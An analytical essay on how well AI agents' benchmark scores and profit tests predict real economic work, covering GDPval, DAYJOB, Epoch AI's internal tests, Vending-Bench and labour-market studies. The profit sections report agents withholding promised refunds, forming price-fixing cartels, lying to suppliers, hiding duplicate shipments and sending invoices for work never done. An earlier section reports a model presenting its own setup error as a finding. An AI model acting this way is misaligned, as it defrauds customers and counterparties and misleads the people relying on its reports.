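Suppose a job has 20 steps, each dependent on the one before, and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish 95% of such jobs without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. If someone catches and corrects half of the errors as they occur, the error rate per step falls to 2.5%, and the chance of success rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. Halving the number of steps instead would have almost the same effect.

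The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. In 100 of these jobs, the AI takes 2,000 steps and makes about 100 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, they spoil 64 jobs. But one misunderstanding tends to cause several mistakes, and if the errors come in groups of four, they spoil at most 25 jobs. Many errors are also harmless. The calculation shows how a system that looks excellent on single tasks could fail at most jobs made up of them, but the 36% is not an estimate for any real occupation.

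Much depends on who catches the errors. An experienced employee often notices that a number looks odd and checks it. Agents tend to overrate their own work, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects, so it isn't safe to assume they would catch half their own mistakes.

### Instructions that leave things out

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed three benchmarks of paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the newer APEX-Agents. The reviewers, Brand and Burnham, found that in all three an agent gets a single prompt, works alone and hands in a single set of results. It can't ask what the client meant or show anyone a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of self-contained tasks, whose instructions and files supply everything the agent needs and little else.

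None of the three benchmarks sets its tasks within a company that has policies, a strategy and other work going on. Their creators also removed confidential and personal data, which may have made the tasks simpler. Brand and Burnham think the missing context matters less for the Remote Labor Index, since freelancers often know little about the client's business. They expect AI that improves on all three to become more useful in practice, but mostly as an assistant for isolated tasks. A high score would not show that AI could take over a whole job.

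GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. The model had the most trouble working out the missing context.

This is good evidence that the model's success had depended partly on the instructions, because the model and the underlying tasks stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that people are better at filling the gaps, because the researchers don't report giving the short prompts to people, and someone new to the company might have struggled too. An employee can handle a one-line request because she knows where the price list is and how her boss likes his spreadsheets. An AI has to get that knowledge from someone or find it itself.

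### Cluttered folders and short requests

Several benchmarks now make agents look for the information they need. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes a professional about two hours. The agent works in a file system that contains duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. In one task, it must decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folders for that task also hold another client's files and non-European privacy laws. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts.

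Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the clutter. The task writers had used language models to revise the tasks and make them harder, which may have made them less like ordinary work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold held the agents back, because they had to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackaged software the models could already use.

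*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), adds longer tasks and professional software. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the researchers turned these and other commissioned work into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. The agent gets a computer with the relevant programs installed. Wherever possible, a script checks the result, for example by measuring how far a machined surface deviates from the correct shape.

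The best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, earned full marks on 24% of the public tasks. No combination solved more than one of the 38 hardest. The strongest models that Sun and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so newer models would probably do better. When they sorted Claude Opus 4.7's failures, they found that about three-quarters involved misunderstanding the task or approaching it the wrong way. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of opening the program a professional would use, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge.

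However, automatic checking limits which tasks a test can include. The researchers rejected proposals such as "Design an RPG game with monsters", because a script cannot check whether such a game is good. They preferred to have the agent reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. That makes a better test, but game designers are mostly paid to do open-ended work like the proposal the researchers rejected.

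*DAYJOB*, a test that Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) built at the data company Surge AI, comes closest to an ordinary request from a colleague. It has 50 tasks in healthcare and 80 in finance. Its requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and come with 20 or more files on average, while those in GDPval's public set average 337 words and one or two files. The shortest healthcare request in *DAYJOB* is only for "a brief document" about a case for an upcoming meeting. An AI judge checks each attempt against about 50 yes-or-no criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

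| Benchmark | What it adds | Best score | Agent and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Irrelevant and duplicate files | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long projects in professional software | 24.0% | GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026 |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | Short requests, many files | 24.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| DAYJOB, finance | Short requests, many files | 23.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |

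Many of DAYJOB's requests contain a mistake that the person asking hasn't noticed. In one, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund, and someone asks whether anything should delay them. An employee entered a share price quoted in South African cents as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors totaling $132,000 and advised delaying the reports until these were fixed. It missed the $25.7 million error and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay them.

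In another task, a clinician wants a quick look at lab results before sending home a patient with a "textbook" case of Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial paralysis. The patient's chart mentions neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that neck pain with facial weakness could point to a blood vessel problem, then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and approved the discharge. This looks more like a failure of propensity than of capability, because the model had noticed the relevant clue. A test that only required it to interpret the symptoms might not have revealed the failure.

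DAYJOB's scores also offer a rough check on the 20-step calculation. An agent that met each of 47 criteria 97% of the time, independently, would pass about 24% of its attempts and miss at most one criterion in about 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts but missed at most one criterion in only 37.8%, so its errors were concentrated in fewer attempts than independence would predict. This is surely partly because some tasks are harder than others, and partly because a single wrong assumption can cause many errors in an analysis. An agent advising a furniture retailer on whether to expand relied on forecasts that added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. The rest of its analysis was consistent with those forecasts, and it recommended a loan that would have broken the retailer's agreement with its lenders.

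The pass mark is strict. If an attempt needs to meet only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passes 62% of the time in healthcare and 58% in finance. But the criteria all count equally, so an agent could pass at 90% while missing the most important one. Finley and colleagues give no pass rate for human professionals, who would surely miss a criterion now and then, so we can't tell from the scores how far the agents are from replacing them. The scores do show that even the best agents often go wrong when given a short request and a full folder.

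DAYJOB's agents are told not to ask for clarification, although a sensible new employee would. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, includes internal websites and simulated colleagues whom an agent can ask for information. How much this adds depends on how closely the simulated colleagues behave like real ones, who may be busy, forgetful or unsure.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

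In *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho described trying to get the best agents to do tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

His colleagues then built a larger test. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees' work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

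Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. For instance, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but put so much into one graph that it was hard to read, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

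*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On a data centre analysis, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

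That preference makes agents less likely to catch their own errors, because an agent that can't see why the designer's chart is better has no reason to redo its own. Despite the 17-point gap between them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A manager choosing between them based on that index would have missed a large difference in how well they did Epoch's work.

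The models' failure to pass any task is less striking than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that asked for a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. If testers drop the tasks that AI can do, the models will fail the ones that are left. The test is also harder on the models than a job is on employees, who can ask questions and revise a draft after a colleague has read it. And it covers one small organisation, whose staff set the tasks and decided what was good enough. Another employer might have accepted the cluttered graph.

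Still, this is some of the best evidence on whether AI can do a job, because the people who would have to live with the results set the standard. Fable 5.2's average of about 82% is also a large improvement on the failure in February. It suggests that a model can do useful work on most of these tasks while somebody else remains responsible for all of them.

### Changing the job to suit the machine

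Employers can reply that they made jobs by grouping tasks that suited one person, and that they can separate those tasks again. A company doesn't need AI that can do an analyst's whole job if it can use AI for the tasks AI does well and keep people for the rest.

Suppose five analysts each spend 60% of their week producing documents and 40% on meetings, phone calls and finding out what clients want. If they use a model that succeeds 85% of the time, the GDPval formula estimates that each document will take 43% as much of an expert's time as before, including checking the model's work and redoing the failures. Documents then take 26% of each analyst's week instead of 60%, so the work of five people takes 3.3 people's time. Four analysts could do it, even though no AI could have replaced any of the five.

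Epoch has begun to do something like this by partly automating how it makes basic charts. Hong and colleagues expect employers to hand over more tasks to AI as it becomes good enough at each one. Brand and Burnham expect a change like the one programmers have already seen, in which people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Companies can also supply the missing context by tidying their folders, giving agents access to internal documents and writing fuller instructions. Spending half an hour on a 300-word brief is well worthwhile for a manager if the task would take an analyst seven hours. A low score on a test with short requests may therefore be a poor predictor of what AI could do for a company that has learnt to write longer ones.

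This reply is a strong objection to the claim that AI must be able to do whole jobs before it can change how people work. The original inference still fails, though, because the reorganised company needs people for the parts that the test left out. Better briefs also can't prevent every mistake. Nobody could have warned the agent that the share price was in cents, because nobody knew, and the purpose of the request was to find such errors. The firm could add a rule to check the currency unit of every price, but it would probably think of that only after the first mistake.

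## Making a profit as a test

Profit tests a whole job at once, because to make money a business has to choose what to sell, find customers and deal with the results of its earlier mistakes. The test needs no panel of graders, because customers decide whether the work is worth paying for. But an agent can also increase its profit through cheating, price fixing or luck.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

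In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test". An AI gets $100,000 and the instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It has to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and delivery firms, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People may approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman wanted to know what a machine can do in the world, and left aside whether it is intelligent. He expected an AI to pass within about two years, according to *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023).

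His rules are loose in two ways. First, a person who rejects four bad products and approves the fifth has supplied much of the business judgement. Second, if "make $1 million" refers to sales, an agent could buy $100,000 worth of phones, sell them at cost and do this ten times without making a profit. Shin describes the task as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is harder because the money has to grow tenfold.

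Even a tenfold gain proves little if it happens once. Suppose a gambler starts with $100,000, makes only fair bets, and stops when he has $1 million or nothing. Fair bets leave his expected wealth unchanged, so if p is his chance of success,

p × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

and p is 10%. He could manage it with a single bet at nine to one. No system of fair bets gives him a better chance, and a casino's odds are worse than fair. Suleyman's AI has to sell goods, but staking the whole $100,000 on one toy that may or may not become a craze is much the same bet.

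If 20 companies each let a gambling program with a 10% chance of success try once, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the public might hear only about the successes. Testers therefore need to repeat the trial and publish the failures. The same program would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least three times in five, so an agent that did so would be much more convincing.

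### AGI as $100 billion in profit

Microsoft and OpenAI went further and put a profit test in a contract. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The original contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news report on the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

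In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's wording. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

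The $100 billion figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, not on a theory of intelligence. Microsoft alone was aiming for a return of $92 billion on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Keeping its rights until it has been paid makes commercial sense for an investor. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that falls well short of AGI. It could also build AGI and earn much less if its competitors also had AGI and undercut its prices.

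The companies have since dropped the condition in stages. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, but they amended the agreement again two months later. OpenAI now pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). None of the terms in that announcement depends on AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

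### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, has done the most to turn profit into a benchmark. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by its founders Backlund and Petersson, has agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each step is simple, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

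The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swindle the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

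The table gives final balances as of September 2026, averaged over five or six runs. Some come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
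| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

The best agents worked steadily all year and got good prices from suppliers. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in Epoch AI's October test, which was based on the work of Epoch's own staff, but it ended the simulated year with about a third of GPT-6 Astra's balance. Profit in this simulation evidently depends on abilities that matter less for writing reports and making charts.

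Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, and a real person running the machine might earn much less.

### Real shops and real customers

Agents have done much worse with real money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. A second phase went better, according to IntuitionLabs, but Anthropic had changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which helped. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that one of the early shops started with $1,000 and that its agent ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

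By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real machines, with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) blames poor planning and a habit of putting customers' happiness before profit. One agent offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from them at a very high interest rate.

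The experiment closest to Suleyman's test began on November 30, 2026. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website, and that the agents got no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to find customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

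| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Over 77 hours the conclusion was correct, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every business in the experiment. Many sound businesses lose money in their first four days, so the ranking mainly shows which model was most careful with its cash. Suleyman allowed a few months and a hundred times as much money, which would give an agent time to learn from its first customers.

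### Refunds, cartels and invented quotes

Some of the most profitable simulated businesses made part of their money through misconduct. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record on Vending-Bench 2. When a customer complained about an expired Snickers bar, the model promised a refund ($3.50, according to Inc.) and then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters", TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports.

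Andon Labs also runs an "arena" in which several agents operate machines at the same location and compete for customers. Opus 4.6 got a rival there to agree to charge $3 for bottled water. Later models varied widely.

- Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other, unpublished simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
- Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across the six, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).
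- Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But it lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the results.
- Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments.

The instructions pushed the models towards misconduct. The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 makes profit the primary goal and tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and Andon Labs thought it had probably realised that it was in a simulation. A model that thinks its customers are simulated might treat real ones better. The results are still some evidence of the models' propensities, because different models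 behaved very differently under similar instructions. Researchers would need to vary the pressure deliberately to find out how much of the misconduct comes from the wording.

An agent doesn't have to cheat to do well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or plainly made the number up, so honest memory errors don't count.

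It is less clear whether honesty reduced the earnings of Claude Opus 4.8, which behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. At its maximum effort setting, it used about five times as much text for reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. These differences could also have hurt its business.

### Creating value and taking it

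A sale creates value when the customer values the product at more than it costs to supply. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. Suppose water costs a seller $1.50 a bottle, and of 100 passers-by, 60 would pay up to $3.20 and the other 40 up to $2.50. The table compares a competitive price of $2 with a cartel price of $3.

| Price | Bottles sold | Seller's profit | Customers' gain | Value created |
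|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | $50 | $92 | $142 |
| $3 | 60 | $90 | $12 | $102 |

The cartel raises the seller's profit by 80% but destroys $40 of value, because 40 people who would have paid more than the water cost go without it. A benchmark that records only the bank balance would rate the cartel as the better business.

Fraud is simpler, since the seller gains exactly what somebody else loses. The $3.50 that Opus 4.6 kept raised the model's own balance and benefited nobody else. In a September 2026 experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports that the company voided the invoices immediately and that the seven models together earned nothing. If one stranger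 had paid a $500 invoice by mistake, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven.

Bad faith towards competitors can help customers. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of an arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. It deceived the other sellers, but buyers paid a cent less than the agreed minimum. A tester who counted every broken agreement as equally harmful would miss this benefit to buyers.

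A profit test can also miss value because the seller keeps none of it. In the Make Me a Million experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and still ranked below a model that had served nobody.

### Why profit is hard to fake

One argument for using profit as a test is that paying customers do the judging. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Customers have a stronger reason to look closely because they are spending their own money, and they can ask for it back. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran a real iPhone app business for 24 hours. The model's engineering impressed Bottleneck Labs, and a grader who looked only at its code might have given it good marks, but it brought in no new revenue and the experiment lost $447.

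Making a profit also tests long-term planning. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. An agent that buys too many cold drinks in October may be unable to afford what people want in December. In GDPval, by contrast, nothing carries over from one task to the next.

The argument about customers is much weaker for simulations. Vending-Bench 2 has no real customers, and a program calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. An agent could do well by learning how that program behaves, which would be of limited use in running a real vending machine.

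It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* notes, and some newer benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions. A tester could use such a record to separate what an agent earned by finding a cheaper supplier from what it kept by ignoring refunds. Designers of simulations could also estimate the value each agent created, as well as the profit it kept, because they wrote the rules for how customers respond to prices.

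## What task scores predict about output, employment and later progress

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that testing what models can do lets people judge the economic importance of AI before most firms use it. They call adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth lagging indicators, because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread while regulations, habits and procedures caught up.

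Economic data lag because they record changes such as job losses only after they happen. Task scores are available earlier, but they are a leading indicator only if higher scores now are followed by larger effects later, preferably in the same kinds of work. The effects researchers have measured so far match the scores only loosely.

### Programmers with and without AI

The best causal evidence comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from mature software projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Any overall difference in time must therefore come from AI or chance, not from developers saving AI for easy tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The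 developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points.

That trial used tools from early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in METR (2026).

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
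| 10 returning | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

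Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but its data give little evidence of how much larger.

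Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are harder to believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what AI had done for them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value because some of the extra work matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needs. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the overestimates in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

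Time savings on particular tasks also overstate the gain in a whole week's work. METR (2026) estimated from the records of seven of its technical staff that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the rise in productivity. If an engineer spends half her week on tasks that AI speeds up tenfold, the same week's work takes her 55% of the time, so she works about 1.8 times as fast overall.

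Epoch AI examined the output of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex. The share of their working days that produced at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, because nobody knows how long the same engineers would have taken to make the same changes without it.

### What executives report

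Outside programming, much of the evidence is what managers believe. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys by central banks and a university of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on labour productivity. The average estimated productivity gain was 0.29%. These figures come from a revision that People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* dates to March 2026. Another version of the abstract gives the share of firms reporting no impact only as "over 80%".

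Executives can't observe how their firm would have done without AI, so their answers about its effect are opinions. Their answers also vary widely between surveys. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, American firms attributed an average labour productivity gain of 1.8% to AI in 2025 alone and expected 3.0% in 2026. The 2025 figure is about six times what the international survey found for three years.

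National statistics offer a rough check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were adding 3% to the whole economy, productivity would have to be falling for other reasons. More likely, the average over firms counts a small, enthusiastic company as much as a huge one, and some of the executives are too optimistic. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also found no break in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. These totals can't show what AI caused, because investment, demand and other economic conditions also affect them.

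The survey results don't refute the task scores, however. Executives were reporting on the three years ending in the winter of 2025–26. For much of that time, the available models resembled GPT-4o, which matched or beat the experts in only 12.5% of GDPval's comparisons. Models that weak would probably have had only a small effect even if firms had adopted them immediately. Measuring the effect of later models would require a separate survey.

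### Employment and job advertisements

Employment data show the clearest pattern among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 25,000 American firms through their payroll records and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

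This is an association, and economists disagree about what explains it. The Stanford review describes a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. A third found that, after adjustment, some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found little relation between AI exposure and total employment.

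Call centres are an obvious place to look for AI replacing workers. Stanford's data show a substantial decline in employment among young customer service workers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't show that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association.

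Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, come closer to a causal estimate. They had data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of AI models, and 34.8 million American job advertisements from listed companies. To measure how exposed each company was to agents, they fitted its weekly share returns to

return = a + β × (growth in agent use) + c × (market return) + error.

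A company has a high β if its shares tend to rise when agent use grows quickly. This is an indirect measure, but companies with a higher β later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings. A β one standard deviation higher was also associated with 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. This doesn't yet show that agents reduced hiring, since bad news about a company's prospects could affect both its shares and its hiring.

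The researchers therefore fixed each company's exposure at its level just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, then compared how job advertisements changed afterwards. Advertisements grew 4.7% less over six months at companies with one standard deviation more exposure, so a company that would have advertised 1,000 jobs advertised about 950. The fall was in junior and mid-level jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was not statistically significant. Advertised wages did not fall.

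This shows causation only if similar companies with high and low exposure would have changed their advertising in parallel without Anthropic's release. Exposure had no significant relation to advertising before the release, which supports that assumption, but something else could still have affected the exposed companies that autumn. The method also compares companies with one another, so it can't measure the total effect on American employment. If less exposed companies hired the people that more exposed companies didn't, total employment would be unchanged.

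Borri and colleagues also tested three published measures of how far AI overlaps with the tasks of each occupation. These measures are similar to task scores, so if task scores are a leading indicator, the measures should predict where hiring slows. Once the researchers controlled for the companies' other characteristics, the measures were weak predictors of changes in job advertising. The Stanford pattern among young workers does follow one of these measures, so the evidence is mixed.

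OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives reasons why exposure to AI need not displace workers. Customers may want a person, institutions may need somebody to hold accountable, and lower costs may bring in more business. If AI lets a translator do twice as many pages an hour and the price per page halves, translators keep all their hours as long as customers order twice as many pages, but tests of translation quality don't measure how many pages customers will order.

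### Freelance contracts

Freelancers can lose work faster than employees, because a client only has to stop placing orders. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research at UCLA on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. The timing suggests that AI was responsible, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in the same categories, such as the end of the pandemic boom in remote work.

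The Remote Labor Index would have predicted this decline poorly, because it left out content writing, where clients already had a usable substitute.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, describes a growing part of the market. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same field and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, while hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The differences seem to reflect larger jobs more than better pay. These figures too are associations, and clients with big projects may be the ones who ask for AI.

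### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), would expect small effects alongside high scores. They think advanced AI is a transformative technology, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The executive survey fits their view, since two-thirds of the firms had adopted AI but executives who were asked about their own use averaged 1.5 hours a week.

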